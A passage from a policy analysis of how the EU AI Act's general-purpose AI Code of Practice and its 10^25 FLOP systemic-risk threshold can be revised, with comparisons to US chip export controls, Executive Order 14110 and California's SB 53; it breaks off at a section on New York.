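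It is also not settled who would write an update. Article 56 does not mention chairs, and the AI Office appointed the thirteen experts only for the first code. The Office could recruit a new group, or write a small correction itself and ask for reactions. The Commission has said it may propose a "streamlined process" for updates. That would be sensible for fixing a definition, but it could give everyone outside the companies less say. In 2024 and 2025, other participants had four rounds to comment. For an update, the Commission promises only to share the text with signatories "for their consideration" and invite them to sign again.

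#### If a signatory says no

The Commission hasn't said what happens to a company that signed in 2025 and declines the updated version. The signature form refers to the code as published on 10 July 2025, so the company would presumably still be committed to the old text. It could go on relying on that text if the Commission still assessed it as adequate, but if the Commission decided that only the new text was adequate, the company would be in much the same position as Meta.

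Suppose an update required outside testers to examine every new model before release, and two of the five largest signatories refused. The Commission could leave the old version in place for them, so that the update would bind only the signatories that accepted it. Or it could end the old version's status and supervise both companies individually, which would take more staff time. The second option becomes less attractive as more large developers refuse. Signatories therefore have considerable bargaining power over an update, though none has a formal veto.

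A signatory can also withdraw at any time. Its duties under the Act would continue, so withdrawing wouldn't end an investigation into whether it had managed systemic risk properly. The company would also lose the benefits of signing and probably attract attention from the AI Office. That should deter a company from leaving over a minor disagreement, but perhaps not a company that expects a new commitment to delay its models by months.

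A company that hasn't signed the code has no say over an update but may still be affected by it. If the AI Office expects non-signatories to compare their measures with the code, they will also have to explain any gap between their measures and a newly added commitment.

### Can the Commission make the code binding on everyone?

Under the original Article 56 of the AI Act, the Commission used to have the power to approve a code through an implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Act did not define that phrase. One plausible reading was that every provider, including Meta, would have had to follow the code and could not have shown compliance any other way.

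The Commission relied on the adequacy assessment instead of using its power to approve a code by implementing act, and legislators removed that power in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced the relevant paragraph with one that doesn't mention approval or general validity. According to its preamble, approval by implementing act isn't strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity.

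The Act had let companies rely on an "approved" code without making clear whether an adequacy assessment counted as approval. The change also clarified, in the preamble, that it does.

The same amendment gave member states less say in assessing codes. The AI Office and the AI Board used to assess a code together. The European Parliament and Council gave that job to the Commission, which must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. In principle, the Commission could find a revised code adequate even if most member states thought it too weak.

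According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission may impose "common rules" by implementing act if no code could be finalised by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. The experts finished in time and the code was judged adequate. The Commission could probably still use this power if it later decided that advances in AI had made the code inadequate, because the Act requires regular evaluation and sets no clear end date for the inadequacy condition. But a company facing such rules could argue that the power expired in 2025.

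These common rules would apply to Meta as well as OpenAI, without anyone having to sign them. The possibility of such rules gave developers a reason to cooperate in the first drafting round, and may do so again.

The AI Office chose much the same drafting procedure for a separate code on marking and labelling AI-generated content. The fallback for that code is clearer, because the amended Article 50 lets the Commission write common rules whenever it considers the code inadequate and sets no date for doing so.

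### Changing the meaning without changing the text

Many of the code's commitments are general enough that two companies could interpret them differently. The AI Office can narrow those differences without asking signatories to sign again, and it has begun to do so in several ways.

#### The Signatory Taskforce

In the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, companies that signed the code discuss with the Office how to apply it. The taskforce first met on 30 January 2026, and its members include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*). Most signatories have joined (Werner 2026, *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*). Members may comment on draft guidance, though this doesn't replace public consultation, and the taskforce may also collect views from outsiders.

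The taskforce has to meet only once a year, but it held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) says the meeting discussed "marginal-risk" clauses in companies' safety frameworks. These cover cases where a developer might proceed with more capable models because a competitor has already deployed a potentially unsafe one. The AI Office told the companies they should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

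This guidance addresses one of the most important questions in the safety chapter, and it came in a meeting rather than in a revised text. It isn't binding, but it came from the office that will decide whether to open an investigation. A lot still depends on what counts as exceptional, because developers release new models every few months and can usually name a rival they consider less careful.

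At the same meeting, the AI Office reviewed what a copyright measure requires signatories to tell copyright holders about their web crawlers, the programs that collect training data. This includes how the crawlers respond to robots.txt, a file in which website owners state what crawlers may take.

The AI Office publishes a list of members and short summaries of the meetings, leaving out commercially confidential material. This is more than JTC 21 makes public, but the summaries give each conclusion in a sentence or two and don't show which company argued for what. Only signatories can join, so signing also gives a company access to meetings where the AI Office explains its expectations. Meta has no seat.

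#### Guidelines

The Commission published guidelines on the scope of the duties for general-purpose models on 18 July 2025, eight days after the code. Under these guidelines, a company that opts out of a chapter of the code loses the benefit of the code for that subject.

The Commission can use guidelines to settle questions that might otherwise belong in the code. A note from the AI Office in the code's second draft suggested that the passages on the meaning of systemic risk might be better placed in guidelines. Such a move shifts the decision from the code's chairs to the Commission. The chairs had to work through comments from hundreds of participants, and companies could refuse to sign the result. The Commission may consult people on guidelines, but it doesn't need signatures, and a company that disagrees can only ignore the guidelines or eventually argue in court that the Commission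 misread the law.

#### The study of Commitment 8

On 28 October 2026 the Commission published a study of the eighth commitment in the safety and security chapter, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who manage them, and providing assurance that the system works. They must also give those people enough resources and promote a healthy attitude to risk.

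The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines how companies should interpret these rules and what they should do first. It interprets the rules as a court would, based on the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the rules' purpose. It then draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and makes recommendations, including a detailed checklist for assigning the four responsibilities.

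At a small developer, the manager responsible for a risk might also check whether the safeguards against it work. The commitment lists both tasks, but a company could reasonably wonder whether one person may do both. A checklist that required two different people would change how companies organise their staff without changing the code's text. The checklist would have no legal force of its own, but a compliance department would probably follow it because that is cheaper than defending a different reading to the AI Office.

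A study like this can make the code more useful, since vague commitments are easy to sign and hard to check. But detailed interpretation can also add obligations that companies never agreed to, or relax ones they did, without the public comment rounds the original text went through.

#### Enforcement

The AI Office's investigations will probably do more than any checklist to settle what the code requires. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safeguards in response. If the Commission accepts the answers, other signatories will learn roughly how much is enough to comply.

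The same month, three organisations and a group of researchers and members of the European Parliament called on EU leaders to enforce the Act and the code fully. In their open letter, which Uuk summarises, they point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Without that capacity, the AI Office would have to take a company's word that it has complied with a commitment, however strictly the office interprets it.

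## What can the European Commission change by itself, and has it moved the compute threshold?

The Commission can change some parts of the AI Act by delegated act, including the compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, without a new law or any company's signature. The Act presumes that general-purpose models above this threshold pose systemic risk, so the threshold largely determines which companies the code's safety chapter matters to.

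Negotiators agreed on the compute threshold in December 2023. France, Germany and outside experts working for the Commission have since pressed for a higher one. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold.

### How a delegated act works

The Commission's power to adopt delegated acts comes from Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). Article 290 limits these acts to "non-essential elements" of a law and requires that law to define the aims, content, scope and duration of the power.

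The treaty doesn't list the essential elements. In a 2012 case about border surveillance at sea, the Court of Justice held that rules requiring political choices are essential. The AI Act's list of banned practices is presumably essential too. Parliament and Council, for example, used the Digital Omnibus to ban AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The compute threshold is a number, so it is easier to treat as a technical detail, although it decides which developers have the heaviest duties.

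The Commission must consult national experts on a delegated act, but they don't vote on it. Parliament or the Council can block the act by objecting within three months, or six if either extends the period, but the votes are hard to get. Parliament needs a majority of all its members, which means 361 of 720, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against objecting. The Council needs a qualified majority of member states. Neither can amend the text. If both tell the Commission that they won't object, the act can take effect sooner.

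According to the European Commission's page on Article 97, most of these powers run for five years from August 2024 and renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the period ends. Revoking a power does not affect delegated acts already in force. If Parliament revoked the power over the compute threshold because it disliked a new figure, that figure would still apply until the AI Act was amended.

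Making the Commission act is even harder. In 2015 Sweden won a case in the EU's General Court because the Commission had failed to adopt a delegated act with criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals by the legal deadline of December 2013. The AI Act sets no deadline for updating the compute threshold, so a similar case would be much harder to win.

### What the Commission can change

| Subject | What the Commission can do | Article |
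|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses | Add, modify or remove uses on the annexed list, within the areas it already covers | 7 |
| Exemptions | Change the conditions under which a system on that list escapes the high-risk rules | 6 |
| Outside checks | Update the assessment procedures, and require outside assessors for more of the listed uses | 43 |
| Paperwork | Update what technical files, declarations of conformity and model documentation must contain | 11, 47, 53 |
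| Systemic-risk thresholds | Change the compute threshold and add benchmarks and indicators | 51 |
| Designation criteria | Change the criteria for designating individual models as posing systemic risk | 52 |
| Overlapping duties | Limit duties that product-safety laws already cover | 2(13) |
| Assessors' specialisms | Update the categories of AI that assessment bodies can register for | 30(2) |

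The Omnibus added the last two powers in July 2026. The one on overlapping duties could affect many companies, because high-risk AI is often part of a product that another EU law regulates. For example, a company that makes AI for reading hospital scans has to follow the medical-device rules as well as the AI Act, and both require it to manage risks.

Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission can limit duties in Articles 9 to 15, on the AI systems themselves, and Articles 17 to 25, on providers and their supply chains. The European Parliament and Council allow this only if the product law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the duty in question, and the change does not reduce the AI Act's overall level of protection. The Commission must specify the systems, the duties and the extent of each limit, and it must adopt the acts setting these limits by 2 August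 2027. A court could enforce that deadline, whereas the provision on the compute threshold has no enforceable date.

Equivalence will be easier to show for some duties than for others. Product laws are mostly meant to prevent injuries, so the medical-device rules on risk management may be largely equivalent to Article 9 of the AI Act. But Article 10 requires providers to examine their training data for bias, and a law on toys or lifts is unlikely to contain a similar duty. Where it doesn't, the Commission should leave the Article 10 duty in place.

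The European Parliament and Council say in the preamble that the purpose is to make compliance easier and reduce duplication. Manufacturers will have good reason to argue for a broad reading of "equivalent", and the Commission is the first to judge what counts. This delegated power probably comes closest to policymaking, because it lets the Commission switch off duties that legislators wrote.

### What it takes to cross 10²⁵ FLOP

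The Act's extra duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act uses computation as a stand-in for these capabilities.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explain where the six in the formula 6 × parameters × training tokens comes from. Running a token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working backwards to adjust the parameters takes about four. For a model with 300 billion parameters and 5.6 trillion training tokens:

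6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (5.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This model is just over the threshold. Training it on 5.5 trillion tokens instead would bring total compute to 9.9 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold, and produce almost the same model.

Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only part of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only the active ones. The formula works well in practice. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, and a much more detailed calculation gives a result about 6% higher.

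A regulator can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed they achieve. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each running at 40% of a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days. Erben and colleagues prefer this method for regulation because a developer can use it without revealing its model's design. But the two methods' estimates can differ by a factor of two, so whether a model near the threshold exceeds it may depend on the method used.

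Developers can also disagree about which computation counts. Under the Act's preamble, the total includes computation used for activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before its release. If a developer uses a large model to write practice problems for a smaller one, writing the problems could take more computation than training the smaller model on them. Counting that computation could put the smaller model over the threshold.

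#### Notification and rebuttal

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will do so. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers usually know one to three weeks before the main training run begins. The Commission should therefore often hear about a model around the time training starts, before there is anything to test.

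The developer can argue in its notification that the model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply.

The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, leaving out trade secrets. It does not appear to have published one as of early December 2026, so outsiders have to estimate which models are above the threshold.

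### How quickly the threshold ages

In 2023 the threshold was close to the compute used in the largest training runs. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks AI models, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced in December 2023, took 5 × 10²⁵.

The frontier has since moved a long way. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in training computation for the leading language models at five times a year since 2020. If the frontier grows by a factor g each year, a threshold has to grow by the same factor to stay the same distance below it. After t years:

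new threshold = old threshold × gᵗ

If the threshold grew by a factor of g = 5 each year, it would rise from 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023 to 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP in December 2026, which is 5³, or 125, times as high.

For July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, the formula gives a threshold of about 1.3 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of, used about 5 × 10²⁶, four times as much. Gemini 1.0 Ultra used five times the original threshold in December 2023, so the ratio of training compute to the threshold would have stayed roughly constant.

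Small errors in g compound each year, though. Epoch estimates that the growth rate is between four and six times a year, which would put the threshold for December 2026 between 6.4 × 10²⁶ and 2.2 × 10²⁷. The developers of most recent models haven't published the figures that would narrow this range.

#### How many models are above it

Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and it can't rule out another 22. About two new ones appeared each month in 2024, according to its *Data on AI Models*. The newest models on the list date from around mid-2025, so the true number is now almost certainly higher.

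The AI Office does not supervise all of these models. The list includes Chinese models that their developers may not offer in the EU, and three video generators that may not count as general-purpose. It also includes Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training when Epoch made its estimate. Epoch rates only nine of the 33 entries as high-precision. It estimated many of the others from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tested it on models whose compute was known. Mistral Large, estimated at 1.1 × 10²⁵, could easily be below the threshold.

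Forecasts vary even more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. Projections by Erben and colleagues for three dates up to August 2026 range from 25 models to 2,007. A regulator can't plan its staffing on a range that wide, but all the forecasts show the number of models rising.

### Dangerous models below the threshold

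A threshold that rises with the frontier keeps the number of models it covers manageable, but smaller training runs also become more capable. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. The model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek then built a reasoning model, R1, from V3 and reported results close to those of OpenAI's o1, which Epoch AI believes is above the threshold. Epoch thinks OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, such as o3-mini and o4-mini, are probably below it.

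Besides more efficient algorithms, Erben and colleagues give two reasons why training computation is becoming a less reliable guide to a model's ability. Developers can add specific skills after the main run with extra training that uses little computation. They can also run a model for longer on each answer, which improves the answer without adding to the training total.

Suppose efficiency triples each year, so the same ability takes a third of the computation a year later. After three years, a developer could match a 2023 model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP using 10²⁵ ÷ 27, or about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. A threshold meant to catch every model with that ability would have to fall to that level. It would probably cover hundreds of models, since at least 324 were already above 10²³ FLOP by May 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

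The threshold should therefore rise if its purpose is to find the most advanced models of the day, but fall if its purpose is to find every model that could do a certain amount of harm, at least until society has learned to cope with that harm. For instance, a model that helps amateurs attack computer networks is less dangerous once defenders have similar tools.

Under Article 51(3), in the text on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art", but the article does not specify whether to raise or lower the compute threshold. It gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to catch a fixed level of ability. But "state of the art" suggests a threshold that follows the frontier, and so does the definition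 of high-impact capabilities, which compares each model with the most advanced ones. The legal case for raising the threshold is therefore stronger than the case for lowering it, even though the harm that worries legislators doesn't depend on how a model ranks against others.

#### Designating a model individually

The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement. The criteria, in Annex XIII of the Act, include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

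Designation would be a good way to handle efficient models if the Commission used it, but there is no sign yet of a designation decision. The panel has 60 members and had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Designation also comes late by nature because someone must first notice what a model can do, whereas a developer has to notify the Commission once it knows it will cross the compute threshold.

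### Three years of requests to change the number

Industry opposed the compute threshold before it became law. Google (2023) told EU lawmakers in October of that year that criteria based on computation, training data or user numbers were unsuitable. It wanted industry and AI experts to help write a code of practice for the most advanced models. Legislators adopted both a compute threshold and a code of practice.

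France was the first government known to have asked for a change. In January 2025 it asked the Commission to update the threshold by 2 August that year, when the duties for general-purpose models would begin to apply (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). By July Germany was also pushing for a higher threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that both governments wanted to reduce the burden on local firms.

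France has a clear interest in a higher threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the two largest models it lists from Mistral, the French developer, were trained with 1.1 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a tenfold increase in the threshold would free both from the presumption. Epoch lists no German model, so Germany was probably thinking of models that its companies might build later.

The governments had some scientific support. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had chaired one of the groups that drafted the code, was among the experts who favoured revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already lets developers rebut the presumption in exceptional cases, so these experts presumably wanted a route that more developers could use. A mistaken threshold would then do less harm, because a company with a large but harmless model could rebut the presumption.

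The Commission planned to tell member states about its update at an AI Board meeting on 18 September 2025. It preferred to keep the update separate from its wider simplification of digital rules because it could change the threshold by itself. That was reasonable at the time, but it left the threshold out of the Digital Omnibus. Parliament and Council amended dozens of provisions in July 2026 and left Article 51 unchanged.

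In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre published a study by Erben and colleagues that recommended raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year. The Centre had worked closely with the AI Office to assemble a pool of outside experts to advise on classifying models (Joint Research Centre, 2025). The study argued that the threshold should pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that 10²⁵ would catch too many, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. The recommendation doesn't bind the Commission or represent its view. It also isn't independent of Epoch AI's figures, because Jaime Sevilla, one of the study's four authors, runs Epoch.

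A note from early February 2026 ranked the Commission's plans for delegated and implementing acts under the AI Act. The priorities included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relied on reporting by the news service MLex. The top priority was an implementing act on enforcing the rules for general-purpose models, including fines and companies' procedural rights.

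The same note described the criteria for systemic risk as "de-prioritised", along with energy reporting and codes of practice. It was unclear whether this ruled them out for 2026. If these are the criteria for designating individual models, the Commission's order of work is hard to defend, because raising the compute threshold would leave a larger number of dangerous models below it and make good criteria for designating them more necessary.

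Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, the Commission still had not committed to updating the compute threshold, although tens of models were likely to cross it in the following months. When the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August, the Commission's announcement did not mention a new threshold, and no delegated act appears to have followed by early December.

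### Raise it, keep it, index it or replace it

The main proposals produce very different thresholds. The table applies each proposal to December 2026, using Epoch AI's growth rate and its figure for the largest known training run. The lowest threshold also assumes that efficiency triples each year.

| Rule | Threshold in December 2026 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Keep catching the ability that 10²⁵ bought in 2023 | about 4 × 10²³ |
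| Leave the number alone | 10²⁵ |
| Set it at a tenth of the largest known training run | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Raise it tenfold once | 10²⁶ |
| Follow the growth of the frontier since December 2023 | about 1.25 × 10²⁷ |

#### Raising it

The best argument for a higher threshold is that the AI Office is small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began. If dozens of models qualify, each will get little attention, and the office may spend time on a three-year-old model that it could have spent on a new one.

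A threshold of 10²⁶ would have made the list much shorter in mid-2025. Epoch AI gives a numerical estimate for 25 of the 33 listed models, and only two of these, Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3, are above 10²⁶. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called its largest model yet when it was released in February 2025, is at 6.4 × 10²⁵. The shorter list may be too short, since the Commission would have had to rely on designation to cover GPT-4.5, a model near the frontier.

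Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ now would also bring only temporary relief, and the Commission would soon have to start work on the next increase. At fivefold growth a year, the training compute of frontier models increases tenfold in about 17 months. In May 2025 Epoch projected around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2027 figure could be as low as 10 or as high as 80 if AI investment went much worse or better than expected.

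#### Keeping it

The AI Office's limited staff is a weaker reason for raising the compute threshold than it seems, as long as companies comply without close supervision. A developer above the threshold has to assess its model's risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents even if the office never checks. The office can also choose which models to examine first.

Better algorithms strengthen the case for keeping the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, because a developer that uses that much compute today gets a much more capable model than GPT-4 was in 2023. A fixed threshold is also predictable, which matters to a company planning a training run a year ahead.

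The cost falls mainly on companies just above the threshold. OpenAI and Google need a safety team for their largest models anyway, and can use it for their smaller ones. A developer whose only large model was trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations has to build that team from nothing. Making it easier for such a company to rebut the presumption that its model poses systemic risk would be a more targeted fix than raising the threshold for everyone, though the AI Office would need staff to judge the rebuttals.

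#### Indexing it

An indexed threshold would rise by formula, as some pensions rise with prices. Erben and colleagues describe two versions. One sets the threshold at one-tenth of the computation used in the largest known training run, and the other follows the general trend in computation used for frontier models. With either version, the Commission would not have to argue with governments and companies over each increase.

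The version tied to the largest run depends on a single figure, which the developer may keep secret. If one company announced an unusually large run, its competitors could lose their systemic-risk status overnight without changing their models. The version tied to the trend is steadier, but it can diverge from the size of actual training runs. The figure of 1.25 × 10²⁷ in the table is above every training run that Epoch knows of, so based on public information it would cover no models.

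Growth may also slow. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year and expects their length to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. If nothing replaced that source of growth, the yearly growth factor would fall from 5 to about 3.6, and an index still using 5 would be 2.7 times too high after three years. Developers might make up the difference with more chips, so the Commission couldn't safely write the lower factor into the formula either.

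It isn't clear that Article 51(3) permits an automatic formula. The Commission may "amend the thresholds", and a formula could count as an amendment. But Parliament and Council could object only to the formula itself, not to the thresholds it later produced. Reviewing the threshold twice a year, and adopting a new delegated act when the figures justify one, would be slower but would let them object to each change.

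#### Replacing it

CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, criticises the use of a single number. The Act began with rules based on an AI system's purpose, regardless of its technology, and CERRE considers compute thresholds a significant move away from that neutrality. A threshold that counts training FLOP favours some technical choices over others, since a developer can avoid it by shifting computation from training to when the model answers.

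The obvious replacements for the compute threshold are tests of what a model can do and counts of how many people use it. Other studies in the Joint Research Centre's collection examine both. Neither is available when training starts, and a developer that wanted to avoid the extra duties would have little reason to help its model perform its best in a test.

Heim and Koessler defend the use of computation in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an earlier paper with the same main title as the Joint Research Centre study. They argue that computation is currently the most suitable measure because it correlates with capability and risk, regulators can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. They present it as a way to find models that deserve further scrutiny. Computation is better suited to that role than to serving as the only test of which models are dangerous.

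Combining a compute threshold with tests of the finished model therefore seems better than replacing the threshold outright. A developer would notify the Commission when its model crossed the threshold, and test results would then count for more in deciding whether the heavier duties applied. The Commission could make part of this change without new legislation by adding benchmarks under Article 51(3), updating the designation criteria and accepting good test results as grounds for rebutting the compute presumption. Removing the presumption altogether would probably require Parliament and Council to amend the Act.

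## How do governments outside the EU revise their thresholds?

Outside the EU, most governments that have set a compute threshold chose 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. As of early December 2026, none appears to have raised or lowered it. The US federal government wrote two rules using that number and later scrapped both. California, New York and South Korea have since put it into law.

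Recalibrating a threshold keeps the duty but changes which products or companies it covers, whereas a repeal ends the duty, often because a new government never wanted it. Governments outside the EU have made only two clear recalibrations. The US Commerce Department changed its test for AI chips in 2023, and New York changed its definition of a large AI developer in 2026, before its law took effect.

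### US export controls on AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which American goods need an export licence. On 7 October 2022 it began to require one for advanced AI chips going to China. A chip needed a licence only if it both scored at least 4,800 on a measure of computing speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Data exchange matters because developers train large models on thousands of linked chips.

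The speed score multiplies the number of operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 chip performs up to 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

624 × 8 = 4,992

The A100 also had links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it needed a licence. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which computed just as fast but had links of 400 gigabytes per second. It later modified its faster H100 chip in a similar way. Slower links made training less efficient, but Chinese companies could still build large models with these chips.

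The Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, closed this gap. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the rule removed link speed from the test and added "performance density", the speed score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The legal alert *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* explains that this measure is meant to stop companies from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip.

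A chip that scores at least 4,800 now needs a licence however slow its links are, so the A800 does too. A chip that scores at least 1,600 also needs one if its density is at least 5.92. For example, three chips that each score 1,700 and measure 250 square millimetres would together exceed 4,800, but each has a density of 6.8, so it needs a licence by itself.

The rule also created a lower band for less powerful chips, covering scores from 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6 and scores from 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. According to Export Compliance Daily, BIS said this was necessary to control chips below the 2022 limits that were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

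#### Why BIS could act within a year

BIS took about a year to replace the test and did not need a vote in Congress or the agreement of any company. It used an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency has dealt with public comments. The National Law Review notes that the chip rule was due to take effect in mid-November 2023, a month before the comment period closed.

The evidence was also unusually clear because Nvidia publishes its chips' specifications. Officials could see that the A800 differed from the A100 mainly in the one figure that kept it below the limit. Developers rarely publish how much computation they used to train a model, so it is much harder to identify models kept just below a compute threshold.

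Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 2,368, and its density is about 2.9. Both numbers are just outside the lower band. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence, instead of rewriting the test again. The letter worked much like the European Commission's power to designate a single model.

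In January 2026 BIS loosened its policy without changing its 2023 thresholds. It had generally presumed that it would refuse licences for the most powerful chips, but it began to consider applications case by case for chips that scored below 21,000 and had limited memory bandwidth. These included Nvidia's H200, which scores about 15,800. The same chips still needed a licence, but companies had a better chance of getting one.

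### Two federal rules based on 10²⁶

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how they protected the models from theft and the results of their safety tests. No publicly known model exceeded that threshold at the time. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, because a much smaller model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen.

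The numbers were provisional, and the order required the Commerce Secretary to define the technical conditions for reporting, after consulting other departments, and to update them regularly. In September 2024 BIS proposed a regulation that would have kept 10²⁶ for models but narrowed the test for computing clusters, the large groups of linked chips that developers train models on. The order's reporting duty covered a cluster only if its internal connections ran faster than 100 gigabits per second, and BIS proposed raising that figure to 300.

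BIS never finished the regulation. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting duty after just under fifteen months. He objected to the previous administration's approach to AI as a whole, so the revocation is not evidence that 10²⁶ was too high or too low. A threshold that rests on an executive order is fragile because the next president can remove it by signing another order.

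#### The diffusion rule

The Biden administration used the same number in an export rule published on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. The rule, called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, limited chip exports to most countries. It also restricted exports of model weights, the files that contain what a model has learned, if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and its developer kept the weights private.

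The rule exempted models whose weights anyone could download, and also private models that were weaker than the best downloadable one. As companies released better open models, more private models would have become exempt without any decision by BIS. An index tied to the largest training run would depend on a figure that a developer may keep secret, but officials and outsiders can test open models themselves. They would still have to agree on which model is best.

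This was never tested, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Here too, the government was rejecting the policy rather than correcting the threshold. BIS argued that the rule would have held back American innovation and damaged relations with other countries.

### California: a department recommends and the legislature decides

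California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, retained the 10²⁶ threshold. The state Senate gave final approval by 29 to 8 on 13 September 2025, and the bill became law on 29 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. A developer of such a model counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Large developers have the heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

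No state agency can change these numbers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the California Department of Technology can recommend updates to the definitions. The department must review them every year and report to the legislature, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. Under the act, it must consider whether developers could tell before training that a definition would cover them, and whether outsiders could verify this. Both considerations favour thresholds based on computation over those based on capability tests.

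The legislature would then have to pass a bill and the governor would have to sign it. If the department recommended a new number in its first report and the legislature adopted it during 2027, the change would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. At Epoch AI's estimated growth rate, the largest training runs would grow fivefold between the report and that date.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have allowed faster changes by letting a state agency reset the bill's compute threshold by regulation from 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53 gives elected politicians the final decision, which makes it easier for voters to hold someone responsible for the threshold. However, the legislature has to fit technical corrections in among all its other work.

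In its findings, which appear in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature accepts that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The department's annual review might help lawmakers notice when this happens, but it covers only the definitions, so new duties for smaller developers would probably need a separate debate.

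### New York: recalibrated before it took effect

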